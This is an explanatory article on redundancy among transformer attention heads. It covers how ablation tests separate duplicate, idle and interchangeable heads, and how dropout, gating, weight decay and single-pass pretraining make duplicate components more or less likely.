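# How Training Methods Increase or Reduce Redundancy Among Attention Heads

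## What does it mean for attention heads to be redundant, and how can training change it?

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), holds a vector of numbers for each token, and updates those vectors through a stack of layers. Most of the computation treats each token separately, but attention carries information from one token's position to another's. Each attention layer does this through several units that run in parallel, called attention heads. The base version of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, has 12 layers of 12 heads. GPT-2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 1,200 heads in total.

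Researchers can often switch off many of a trained transformer's attention heads with little change in the output. This may be because some heads resemble one another, some do very little, and some can compensate for others that are removed. "Redundancy" can refer to any of these three conditions, but a model can show one without the others, and a change in training can increase one while reducing another.

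### Heads as terms in a sum

For each token, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The match between token *i*'s query and token *j*'s key gives a score, and the softmax function turns token *i*'s scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head's result for token *i* is then a weighted sum of values, which Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, write as

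$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j)}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_i^\top k_l)}, \qquad r_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The original description of the transformer stacks the results of all heads into one long vector and multiplies it by an output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that this is the same as a sum. Cut the output matrix into one block per head, and the product becomes

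$$W_O\,[r^{1};\dots;r^{H}] = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{h}\, r^{h}$$

Each head works independently of the others in its layer and adds its own vector to the residual stream, a running total that all later layers read.

Because the layer is a sum, removing a head has an exact meaning. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put a switch in front of each term:

$$\text{MHAtt}(x) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \xi_h\, \text{Att}_h(x), \qquad \xi_h \in \{0,1\}$$

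Setting a head's switch to 0 removes that head's term and leaves the layer's other terms unchanged. Heads in later layers then receive a different total, so they may behave differently.

This is one form of ablation, which means replacing a component's output with zero, an average or a value from another input to see what changes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that experimenters must make, including the replacement value and the token positions, and argues that existing results are sensitive to each of them. Pruning removes components permanently, usually to make a model smaller or faster. A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. Researchers find circuits largely by ablation. Overlap between heads makes circuits harder to find, because ablating one head changes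 nothing if another does the same work.

### Alike, unneeded or interchangeable

Similarity is the easiest condition to measure. *Leveraging redundancy in attention with Reuse Transformers* (2021) compares the attention weights of heads in neighbouring layers on a scale from 0 to 1. In a 24-layer BERT with 16 heads per layer, the best-matched head in a layer had a similarity of about 0.8 to a head in the previous layer, while some heads had no close match. Clark and colleagues also found that heads in the same BERT layer tend to behave similarly.

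A head's attention weights determine which tokens it reads from, but Elhage and colleagues stress that this choice is separable from what the head reads there and what it writes. Two heads can therefore attend to the same word and copy different facts about it. Heads can also have similar attention patterns because they are idle. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, over half of all attention goes to the separator token that marks the end of a text segment. Clark and colleagues found that changing this attention barely alters the output, and they suspect that a head attends there when its usual function does not apply.

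Whether a model needs a head depends on how well it performs without it. Two studies from 2019 brought this question to wide attention. Michel and colleagues removed the 96 encoder heads of an English–French translation model one at a time and found a significant change in BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations, for only 8 of them. They could also prune 20% of that model's heads together, and 40% of BERT's, without noticeable harm. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues removed 38 of 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model, with further training that let the remaining heads adjust, and BLEU fell by 0.15.

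Whether a head is redundant depends on what is measured. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, searched for heads they could switch off in GPT-2-XL without making it worse at predicting Wikipedia text. They switched off 729 of the 1,200, and perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text; lower is better) improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Switching off 729 heads at random raised it to 146.82. A search based on a different benchmark, which tests whether the model can predict the last word of a passage, found a different set of 558 heads. The 729 heads that the model didn't need for Wikipedia text did matter for reciting memorised text. Without them, the number of memorised training passages that the model recited from a 16-token prompt fell from 5,590 to 315.

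Some of the 729 removed heads may have duplicated heads among the 471 that stayed, so even this large a removal does not show that all 729 were idle. Strictly, a head is unneeded if removing it does little harm even when the heads most like it are also gone. If removing it does little harm only because another head does the same work, or can do it, the two are interchangeable, which is redundancy in the proper sense. This includes backup heads, which contribute little until another head fails.

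### A test with two heads

Take an invented model with two heads, A and B, and measure the loss, the prediction error that training tries to lower. Removing A raises the loss by 0.1. Removing B also raises it by 0.1. On this evidence both look dispensable. Now remove them together. If the loss rises by 2.0, the joint effect exceeds the sum of the single effects by 1.8, and the heads are redundant: either can do the job, but the model needs one of them. If the loss rises by only 0.2, the heads are merely unneeded. In symbols, with Δ for the rise in loss,

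$$I(A,B) = \Delta(A,B) - \Delta(A) - \Delta(B)$$

A third outcome is possible, in which the two heads depend on each other and losing either one already does all the damage.

| Relation between A and B | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Joint minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | +1.8 |
| Both unneeded | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Mutually dependent | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

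Interpretability researchers often describe the first and last rows as logic gates. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) treats redundant backup heads as an OR gate, where corrupting either input alone has no effect. It treats a head that relies on an earlier head as an AND gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds an ADDER gate for parts whose effects add up.

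Papers use "redundancy" differently, so a reader has to check whether it means that the joint effect of two heads is larger or smaller than the sum of their individual effects. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a study of a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from colliders, uses the term for pairs whose joint effect is *smaller*. In its most extreme pair, the joint damage was 0.732 and the sum was 2.244. At least one of those heads must have done more damage alone than the two did together, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that either could replace the other.

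The same arithmetic applies to the 2019 results from Michel and colleagues. The score changes they list for removing each of the 96 encoder heads alone add up to a gain of about 2.6 BLEU, but removing 80% of those heads together lowered the score from about 36 to about 30. So the heads interact, although we cannot tell from these totals which heads compensate for which others.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a case where the redundant partners are known. GPT-2-small, which has 144 heads, can fill in "Mary" at the end of a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. Earlier work had traced the circuit for this task, including three heads that write the correct name and eight documented backups. The paper measures the model's margin for "Mary" over "John", which is 2.57 in the intact model.

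| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Anyone who tested only the three main heads would conclude that they were barely needed, since their effects add up almost exactly. The redundancy appears only when the backup heads are removed too. How well the two-head test works therefore depends on which heads are paired, and interactions among three or more heads may not show up in any pair.

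Gong and colleagues also prove that a model can contain a dormant backup and an irrelevant head that give identical results in every measurement of single heads on the intact model. In GPT-2-small, ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone separated the backups from other heads with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much that effect grew once the main heads were removed scored 0.94.

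Most pruning methods score each head separately. Livertovsky, Somin and Singer (2026) argue in *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* that such scores ignore overlap between heads. They instead group heads by their attention patterns and keep the most important head in each group. This is an improvement if heads with similar attention patterns can also replace each other, which needs to be tested separately.

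### What ordinary training produces

Standard training lowers prediction error, and its loss has no term for overlap between heads, so any redundancy is a by-product. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) studies how redundancy arises in a model simple enough to solve. Each input is a sequence of random vectors of dimension *D*. One vector, at an unknown position, also carries a signal, which is a mixture of *F* hidden directions. The task is to output that vector. The model is a single attention layer that averages the outputs of its *H* heads. Each head has one learned vector, which determines where it attends.

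Training goes through two phases. At first all heads move together towards the average signal, and they do so quickly. They then stay nearly identical for a while, because heads in the same state receive the same updates. Only the small differences left by random initialisation can separate them. If *m* is the size of such a difference, it grows as

$$m(\tau) = m_0\, e^{c\tau}, \qquad m_0 \propto 1/\sqrt{D}$$

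where *τ* is training time and *c* depends on the task, so the heads need a time proportional to log *D* to come apart. In a simulation with *D* = 10,000 they began to learn the shared direction at about time 1 and to separate at about time 10. After that they pick up the remaining directions one by one, starting with those along which the signal varies most.

This process does not match the number of heads to the number of hidden directions. When Sagitova and colleagues pruned the trained layer and rescaled what was left, they could remove roughly *H* − *F* heads without serious loss, leaving about one per hidden direction. The surplus heads did harm in this model because softmax weights must add up to one, so a head that detects nothing relevant still passes on noise. Versions of softmax that let a head output nothing gave lower error when the signal could point in opposite directions.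 Surplus heads do no harm in other solvable models, so this finding may not be general. The model also has only one layer, so no later heads can compensate for those removed.

Real training shows a similar progression. Michel and colleagues pruned a small German–English translation model after each pass through its training data. After each of the first two passes, the translation score fell in proportion to the share of heads removed, as it would if all heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of heads and keep 85–90% of the score.

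### Three ways to apply pressure

Training can be made to favour or discourage overlap, and the invented heads A and B show how the incentives differ.

One method removes parts at random during training, so that the model has to predict well without them. Ordinary dropout removes single numbers. In *Scheduled DropHead*, Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2020) remove whole heads. The 2019 pruning results motivated them to stop a few heads from dominating. Suppose each head is independently removed with probability 0.1. For the interchangeable pair, the expected rise in loss is 2 × 0.09 × 0.1 from losing one head plus 0.01 × 2.0 from losing both, or 0.038 in total. If A did all the work alone and removing it raised the loss by 2.0, the expected rise would be 0.2. Random removal therefore favours spare copies, provided that the model has room for them and training finds them. Clark and colleagues suggested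 that dropout on attention weights might be one reason BERT's heads look so alike.

Selection, by contrast, reduces redundancy. Voita and colleagues multiply each head's output by a learned gate and add a penalty to the loss for every gate likely to be open. With a penalty of 0.15 per head, keeping both A and B adds 0.30 to the total loss. Keeping one adds 0.25, which is the penalty plus the 0.1 increase from losing the other head, and keeping neither adds 2.0. The total is lowest with one gate closed, so training removes the redundant head.

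The remaining option, a diversity penalty, adds a term to the loss that grows as heads become more alike. It acts directly on likeness, and its effect on the other two conditions depends on what it compares. If it compares attention patterns, A and B can lower it by attending to different words while still writing the same answer into the residual stream. They would then look different, but the damage from removing both would still be 2.0.

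## Does switching off units at random make a network keep spare copies?

Random removal is the most common of these three kinds of pressure. The calculation for heads A and B assumed that training removes whole heads, but ordinary dropout removes single numbers inside the network, called units or neurons. Published accounts differ on whether a network trained this way should hold several copies of anything important or fewer duplicates than it would without dropout.

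### How dropout works

*Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) gives the standard description of the method. For each training example, dropout switches each unit off with probability *p*, independently of the others. The remaining units compute the output, and the training update ignores the missing ones. A network with *n* units therefore has 2ⁿ possible thinned versions, which share weights. After training, the network uses every unit.

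This creates a mismatch. At *p* = 0.2 a layer receives on average only 80% of its usual input during training, but all of it afterwards. Srivastava and colleagues corrected for this by shrinking the weights after training. An equivalent method, now more usual, enlarges the surviving units during training instead:

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{m\,x}{1-p}, \qquad m = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p \\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

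A unit with activity 1 then passes on 1.25 four times out of five and 0 otherwise, which averages to 1.

Dropout was meant to reduce overfitting, where a network does well on its training data and badly on new data. In ordinary training, a unit can learn to correct another unit's mistakes in ways that often fail on new examples. Dropout discourages this because a unit can't rely on another that is often switched off. Srivastava and colleagues trained two networks to reproduce images of handwritten digits through a layer of 256 units. Without dropout, most individual units detected nothing recognisable. With dropout at *p* = 0.5, they detected edges, strokes and spots, and the two networks reproduced new images about equally well. Dropout made these units more useful individually, which is not the same as making them duplicates.

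### Why sharing reduces the noise

The case for duplicates comes from a short calculation. Suppose that a unit with activity *x* feeds a later unit through a weight *w*, so that it contributes *wx*. Dropout leaves the average contribution unchanged but makes it vary from step to step. Since *m* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), the contribution has variance

$$\text{Var}\!\left(\frac{m\,w x}{1-p}\right) = \frac{w^2x^2\,p(1-p)}{(1-p)^2} = w^2x^2\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

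Now split the same contribution equally over *k* copies, each supplying *wx*/*k*. Dropout removes them independently, so their variances add:

$$k\left(\frac{wx}{k}\right)^2\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{k}\,w^2x^2\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For *wx* = 1 and *p* = 0.2, one unit and four copies compare as follows.

| | One unit | Four copies |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of each surviving unit | 1.25 | 0.3125 |
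| Variance of the total | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Standard deviation of the total | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Chance that the whole contribution vanishes | 0.2 | 0.0016 |

Training minimises the loss averaged over these random removals. For a squared-error loss, that average equals the squared error of the average output plus the output's variance. Four copies therefore lower the loss by 0.1875 without changing the network's average output.

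Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, prove a related result for networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps. Let *v*ᵢ be the weights into hidden unit *i* and *u*ᵢ the weights out of it. Under their assumptions about the data, training with dropout amounts to minimising the ordinary squared error plus a penalty,

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i \lVert u_i\rVert^2\,\lVert v_i\rVert^2$$

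At the best solution, the product of the two lengths is the same for every hidden unit, so dropout favours having many units with limited influence rather than a few important ones.

Equal influence doesn't require identical units. Suppose two hidden units must pass on two features, one of strength 4 and one of strength 1. If each unit carries one feature, the sum in the penalty is 4² + 1² = 17. If each unit carries a mixture of both, with the second feature's sign reversed in one of them, the network computes the same function and the sum is 2.5² + 2.5² = 12.5. The mixed arrangement has a lower penalty under dropout, but neither unit is a copy of the other.

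The variance calculation also predicts copies that share the work, but it does not by itself predict dormant ones. If one unit supplies the whole contribution and its copy supplies nothing, the variance stays at 0.25, the same as without the copy. Copies that share the work do not compensate for each other either. Ablating one of the four copies after training reduces the total from 1 to 0.75 unless a later part of the network makes up the difference.

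A dormant copy could still reduce error if it became active only when the main unit was missing. With *p* = 0.2, both would be off 4% of the time, for an average squared error of 0.04, compared with 0.125 for two units that share equally. The copy would have to be late enough in the network to detect that the main unit was missing, and training would have to produce this arrangement. The calculation with fixed shares doesn't show whether it would.

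### How much removal a network tolerates

Copies take up units that could do something else. Srivastava and colleagues considered whether a network might keep many copies of each unit to guard against losing some, and rejected this as "a poor solution". They compared it to sending a message over a noisy line, where repeating every symbol is wasteful. Sending each of four bits three times takes twelve bits, while a Hamming code can correct any single error with seven, by adding three check bits computed from the message.

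Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, thought that dropout would lead to only as much copying as necessary. A network that memorises its training data could store the same information in several units, but training would not favour more copies than the dropout rate required. The copies should therefore stop protecting the network when units are removed at a higher rate than in training. Three copies are all lost one time in a thousand if each has a 10% chance of removal, but one time in eight if the chance is 50%.

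To test this, Morcos and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Some networks learned the true labels, and others learned randomly shuffled labels. After training, they set more and more units to zero in random order and measured accuracy on the training data, because a network can only memorise random labels, not generalise from them.

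All the networks lost little accuracy until the share of ablated units reached the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, networks trained on true labels kept much more of their accuracy than those trained on random labels, which failed quickly. This fits a suggestion from the early 1990s by Judd and Munro, who treated a hidden layer as a noisy channel and expected random faults during training to produce codes that resist the same kind of noise.

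The true-label networks' robustness is harder to explain by copying. Those trained at dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 were about equally robust, although a higher rate should have led to more copies. Morcos and colleagues instead argued that networks that find real structure tolerate ablation because they need less of their capacity than networks that memorise, so a random ablation is less likely to hit a unit in use. If they are right, many of the removed units were unneeded, and tolerance of random ablation is weak evidence for spare copies. The comparison also didn't include a network trained without dropout, so it can't show how much of the robustness, if any, came from dropout.

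Other results in the same paper show that networks can become more robust without random removal. During training, batch normalisation rescales each unit's activity using its average and spread over a batch of examples. Convolutional networks trained with it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, tolerated ablation consistently and substantially better than networks trained without it. Batch normalisation also made units less specific to single classes of image. Among 200 networks trained on the same photographs and differing only in their random starting point, the order of the data and the learning rate, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst.

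### Looking for the copies directly

Ablation alone can't distinguish duplicate units from idle ones, so some researchers have measured how much information units share. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, trained networks with two layers of ten neurons on two tasks, using dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The COPY task was to output the first of two input bits and ignore the second. The XOR task was to output 1 if the two bits differed and 0 if they matched.

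For each pair of neurons in a layer, they calculated how much information each neuron carried about the state of the next layer, and took the smaller amount as the pair's redundancy:

$$R(X_1,X_2;Y) = \min\{I(X_1;Y),\, I(X_2;Y)\}$$

Here *I* is mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about *Y* from knowing *X*. They averaged this over all pairs of neurons and divided by the total information. They also measured synergy, the information a pair provides together but neither neuron provides alone.

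Dropout raised redundancy in the hidden layers on both tasks. In the published version, Proca and colleagues compared 20 networks per condition and found the increase highly significant. Networks trained with dropout also tolerated more ablation. On COPY, the researchers could remove more than half of the neurons, starting with the most synergistic, before performance suffered. On XOR, removing the most synergistic neurons still caused rapid failure, though removing the least synergistic ones did much less damage.

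A likely reason is that no single neuron of this kind can compute XOR. The computation needs at least two neurons, and at a dropout rate of 0.5 both stay on only a quarter of the time, while a single neuron stays on half the time. A spare copy of a computation that needs several neurons therefore takes more units and gives less protection than a spare copy of a single neuron, and these networks had only ten units per layer.

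A weakness of the redundancy measure is that it compares only the amount of information neurons carry, not its content. If one neuron carries one bit about the next layer and another neuron carries a different bit, the formula still gives one bit of redundancy. Proca and colleagues got consistent results with a second formula, but it also gives one bit of redundancy in this example. The ablations on COPY are better evidence that neurons could work without one another.

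Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, avoid part of the problem by measuring two things separately. For a layer of *n* neurons and a target *Y*, such as the correct label, they define

$$\bar r = \frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y)}{I(X;Y)}, \qquad \bar v = \frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y\mid X_{-i})}{I(X;Y)}$$

where *X* is the whole layer and *X*₋ᵢ is the layer without neuron *i*. The average degree of redundancy, $\bar r$, is the number of single neurons that could supply a typical piece of information. The average degree of vulnerability, $\bar v$, is the number of neurons without which the information would be lost. Three exact copies give $\bar r = 3$ and $\bar v = 0$. But if any two of three neurons are enough to recover a piece of information and no single one is, both numbers are 0. The information then survives any single loss although no neuron duplicates another, much as in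 the Hamming code.

They trained digit classifiers with some layers of only five neurons, and in some networks they switched off one random neuron in one of these layers at every training step. This reduced that layer's vulnerability roughly a hundredfold. Redundancy rose only moderately, and only in the first of the three layers they studied. Accuracy on new images stayed almost the same. When they switched off single neurons after training, accuracy fell by less than 0.3% on average in the layers trained this way, compared with 2.8–16.9% in the standard networks.

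So dropout can make a layer much more robust with little increase in the number of neurons that hold the same information. The standard layers were already fairly redundant, which may have left less room for an increase. Gutknecht and colleagues point out that accuracy can fall even when the remaining neurons still hold the information, because later layers have fixed weights and may not be able to use it. Dropout trains those later layers to work with incomplete input, so part of its effect may come from changes in those layers.

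A third way to measure redundancy is to look at how similar neurons are. *RED* (2021) describes a method that compresses image classifiers partly by merging redundant neurons. When the experimenters retrained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 with dropout in the last layer, merging could remove a considerably larger share of the parameters on average. The paper notes that one might expect dropout to reduce redundancy instead, because it prevents neurons from depending on each other. However, results varied widely across the ten runs at each dropout rate, and the test applied dropout to only one layer.

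### What copies cost in capacity

A network that uses several units for one feature has fewer left for others. This conflicts with superposition, which Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* defines as representing more features than a model has dimensions. The model represents each feature as a direction in the space of its units' activities. These directions are not quite perpendicular, so features interfere slightly, but this does little harm if few features are present at once.

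Edoardo Pona tested the conflict in a post, *Superposition and Dropout*, using the same small model. It compresses a list of features *x* into a shorter hidden vector and tries to reconstruct it:

$$h = \text{dropout}(Wx), \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The model used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features, two hidden units and no dropout, it represented all five features when they were rare, in directions that formed a regular pentagon. With dropout, it never represented all five. At most, it placed pairs of features in opposite directions along individual units. A larger model with 20 features and five hidden units also used more dimensions per feature when trained with dropout.

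Dropout also made reconstruction worse. A rate of 0.4 clearly hurt performance, while a rate of 0.15 reduced both performance and superposition by less. Longer training did not close the gap in performance. The difference in superposition did not simply reflect worse performance, because a model without dropout that Pona trained only to the same performance still had much more superposition. Dropout slightly increased superposition only in a model whose features differed in importance and were often present together, where it also led to weak representations of the less important features.

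Pona's tentative explanation is that a feature spread over *n* units loses none of them to dropout with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 0.4, this probability is 60% for one unit and about 22% for three. This can't be the full explanation, since the variance calculation shows that each loss also becomes smaller when more units share the feature. Interference probably matters too. If one feature activates two units as (1, 1) and another activates them as (1, −1), they don't interfere while both units work. If dropout switches off the second unit, the two features look identical.

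Another post, *Dropout can create a privileged basis in the ReLU output model*, found the same general trend, except that low dropout rates sometimes increased superposition. Low rates also pushed features away from alignment with single units, and features aligned only at rates above about 50%. BERT and GPT-2 used a rate of 10%, so results from heavy dropout in toy models may not apply to them.

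### From units to heads

None of these experiments tested attention heads, and transformers apply dropout in ways that make duplicate heads less useful than duplicate units. BERT and GPT-2 apply dropout to the attention weights and to each layer's output before adding that output to the residual stream.

In BERT-base, each head outputs a vector of 64 numbers per token. If dropout removed these numbers independently at *p* = 0.1, all 64 would vanish together with probability 10⁻⁶⁴, so the network would almost never train with a whole head missing. Spreading the head's contribution over 64 numbers also reduces the noise from dropout. If each number contributes equally to what a later layer reads, the noise has a standard deviation of about 4% of the head's contribution, compared with 33% if dropout removed the whole head at once, as DropHead does. Adding a second head that took over half the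 work would only reduce the noise from 4% to 3%.

Dropout on the layer's output gives even less reason to duplicate a head within the same layer, because it acts after the layer sums its heads' outputs. If two heads write the same vector, dropout removes the same entries from both, so splitting the work between them doesn't reduce the noise. A duplicate in another layer does reduce it, because dropout chooses which entries to remove independently in each layer.

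Dropout on attention weights sets each weight to zero with probability *p* and scales up the others, so a head temporarily can't read from some tokens. A head that spreads its attention over many tokens loses little. But if a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, removing that single weight erases nearly all its output at that position. At *p* = 0.1 this happens one time in ten, and the noise is about as large as if dropout had removed the whole head. Because the removals are independent across heads, the variance of this noise halves if two heads read the same token and split the output equally. This is a plausible mechanism for the suggestion by Clark and colleagues that attention dropout encourages similar heads, at least when the heads are sharply focused. Dropout on single units gives little reason to expect the same effect.

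## Do language models still train with dropout, and what changes without it?

Dropout was standard in language models when BERT and GPT-2 were developed. Most developers of large models have since stopped using it in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers still use it mainly in shorter, later stages and when training text is scarce. Much of the best-known work on redundant heads studied models from the dropout era, so its results may not apply to newer models.

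### Rates in the early models

In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, the base model used a dropout rate of 0.1. The big model used 0.3 for English–German translation but 0.1 for English–French. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) gives 0.3 as the original rate, but that was the rate only for the big English–German model.

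The big English–German model, which had the higher dropout rate, repeated its training data more often than the big English–French model. Each trained for 300,000 steps on batches of about 25,000 source tokens, or about 7.5 billion tokens in total. If an average sentence has 25 tokens, the English–German model made about 67 passes over its 4.5 million sentence pairs, while the English–French model made about 8 passes over its 36 million.

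Dropout helped at this level of repetition. On English–German development data, the base model scored 25.8 BLEU with a dropout rate of 0.1, 25.5 with 0.2 and 24.6 without dropout. Its perplexity was 4.92 with a rate of 0.1 and 5.77 without dropout.

| Model | Dropout rate | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer base, English–German | 0.1 | about 22 (estimate) |
| Transformer big, English–German | 0.3 | about 67 (estimate) |
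| Transformer big, English–French | 0.1 | about 8 (estimate) |
| GPT | 0.1 | 100 |
| BERT | 0.1 | about 40 |
| GPT-2 | not stated | not stated |

*BERT* (2018) reports a dropout rate of 0.1 on all layers, and *RoBERTa* (2019), a replication study, adds that this included the attention weights. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper, gives no dropout rate and says only that the model largely follows its predecessor, GPT. The usual figure of 0.1 is also the default for GPT-2 in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, but that doesn't prove OpenAI used it. The GPT-2 paper also reports that all four sizes of the model still underfitted their training text, so there was little overfitting for dropout to prevent.

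*ALBERT* (2019) describes an early decision to remove dropout. ALBERT is a variant of BERT in which all layers share one set of weights. Its largest versions showed no overfitting after a million training steps, so the developers removed dropout to increase the model's usable capacity. Its accuracy at predicting hidden words rose significantly, and its average score on five language tasks rose from 90.4 to 90.7, with small gains on all five. The paper cautions that ALBERT's shared weights make it a special case.

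### Why a single pass leaves little overfitting

Suppose a model has weights *θ*ₜ at step *t* and trains on a piece of text *x*ₜ. Let ℓ be the loss on that text and *L* the average loss over all the text the model might meet. If *x*ₜ is new and drawn at random, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \ell(\theta_t, x_t)\,\big|\,\theta_t\big] = \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

On average, each update therefore moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss on unseen text. The equation no longer holds on a second pass, because earlier updates have already fitted the weights to *x*ₜ. The model can then lower its training loss by memorising details that don't help on other text.

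Komatsuzaki (2019) made this argument in *One Epoch Is All You Need*, when repeating training data was still normal, and tested it on a transformer with 45 million parameters. One version trained on 45 million tokens ten times, and another on 450 million tokens once. Without dropout, the single-pass model needed 20,000 steps to match the best loss that the repeated-data model reached in 65,000. Adding dropout to single-pass training only slowed learning, and higher rates slowed it more. With dropout, repeating the text made little difference, which Komatsuzaki took as a sign that dropout prevents the model from memorising individual examples well.

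More data doesn't remove dropout's pressure to spread work out, because the penalty that Mianjy and colleagues derived doesn't depend on the number of training examples.

*No Train No Gain* (2023) describes training for about one pass over the data as typical even of the largest language models. Meta's report on LLaMA, an open model from that year, mentions no dropout in pretraining. According to the blog post *Why dropout disappeared from modern LLMs*, the released settings for Pythia, a family of open research models, put the dropout rate at 0, and low or zero rates were the general pattern among open models of that period. The evidence is often indirect, because a report may leave dropout out of its list of settings even if the rate wasn't zero. The developers of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini have not published their rates.

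Dropout may be useful for more than preventing overfitting. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32c*, accepts that single-pass training reduces the need for dropout, but compares dropout to the compulsory holidays that financial firms impose so that they don't depend on any one employee. On this view, spreading knowledge across a model's weights could be good in itself.

### Testing models with and without dropout

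Liu and colleagues tested whether dropout has any such benefit in single-pass pretraining. They trained BERT-base, which predicts hidden words, at dropout rates of 0 and 0.1. They also trained the 160-million- and 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia models, which predict the next token, at rates of 0 and 0.3.

The models trained without dropout did better at predicting text. They also did better on benchmarks that test whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one (BLiMP), can answer questions about a passage (SQuAD), and can judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI).

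The main Pythia comparison used an unusually high dropout rate of 0.3. The variance of dropout's noise is nearly four times as large at that rate as at the GPT-2-era rate of 0.1, so the harm at 0.3 doesn't show how much 0.1 would harm a model of this type.

Liu and colleagues also tried early dropout, using dropout only for the first 35% of training. The idea came from *Dropout Reduces Underfitting* (2023), a study of image classifiers in which early dropout helped underfitting models reach a lower training loss. In the Pythia models, early dropout gave worse results than no dropout.

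Results for very small models are more mixed. In *STLM Engineering Report*, Hillier, Guertler and colleagues (2024) studied language models with fewer than 100 million parameters. Dropout helped when the models overfitted, as expected, but there were signs that it could also improve the fit when data were plentiful. They concluded that the existing explanation for this second benefit does not apply to language models.

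### Are facts harder to edit after dropout?

Liu and colleagues then used two editing methods, MEND and ReFT, to test how easily they could change a fact that a model had learned. MEND takes the gradient, the change in weights that ordinary training on the new fact would make, and uses a small trained network to make it more precise. ReFT leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns to adjust the vectors that the model computes as it runs.

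Edits with MEND succeeded more often in models trained without dropout, but dropout made no difference to edits with ReFT. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store several copies of a fact, so an edit to the weights has to change all of them. This would also fit the ReFT result, because if several copies write to the residual stream, a method that adjusts the stream after that point can change their combined output without finding each one.

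However, they did not measure copies. Dropout might instead spread one representation over many weights without duplicating it, as in the earlier example where two units each carried a mixture of two features. A fact stored this way might also be hard to change precisely. The models trained without dropout also predicted text better, which could have made their gradients more useful to MEND. Ablating the suspected copies one at a time and then together, as in the two-head test, could separate these explanations.

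The experiment was also about facts, not attention heads. A model could store one fact in several places without having any two heads that can replace each other.

### When training text repeats

Developers of large models are running short of new high-quality text and have returned to training on the same text more than once. This restores the original reason for using dropout, which was to reduce overfitting, but recent studies of training on repeated data often use other methods.

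Weight decay shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every training step. A common setting is 0.1, but *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that the best setting was 1.6 for a model with 300 million parameters trained for 16 passes over its data, and 3.2 for one with 1.4 billion trained for 8. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that stronger weight decay made single-pass training worse at every compute budget, but became the best choice once compute was large relative to the available data. With 100 million tokens of distinct text, a setting of 1.0 became best at about 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. With 400 million tokens, it became best only at more than ten times that amount.

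Weight decay and dropout may prevent the same overfitting, but they affect duplicate units differently. Suppose a hidden unit in a simple linear network has incoming weights *v* and outgoing weights *u*. Replacing it with *k* copies, each with weights $v/\sqrt{k}$ and $u/\sqrt{k}$, leaves the network's output unchanged. If we treat weight decay as a penalty on squared weights, the two penalties change as follows.

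| | One unit | *k* copies |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | ‖*u*‖² + ‖*v*‖² | ‖*u*‖² + ‖*v*‖² |
| Dropout | ‖*u*‖²‖*v*‖² | ‖*u*‖²‖*v*‖² / *k* |

Dropout encourages duplicate components, while weight decay generally neither encourages nor discourages them. For attention heads, however, weight decay slightly discourages duplication. Several heads can divide the weights that produce their output, but each needs a full set of query and key weights to attend to the same tokens, and weight decay penalises those additional weights. Replacing dropout with weight decay therefore removes an incentive for duplicate heads and adds a small one against them.

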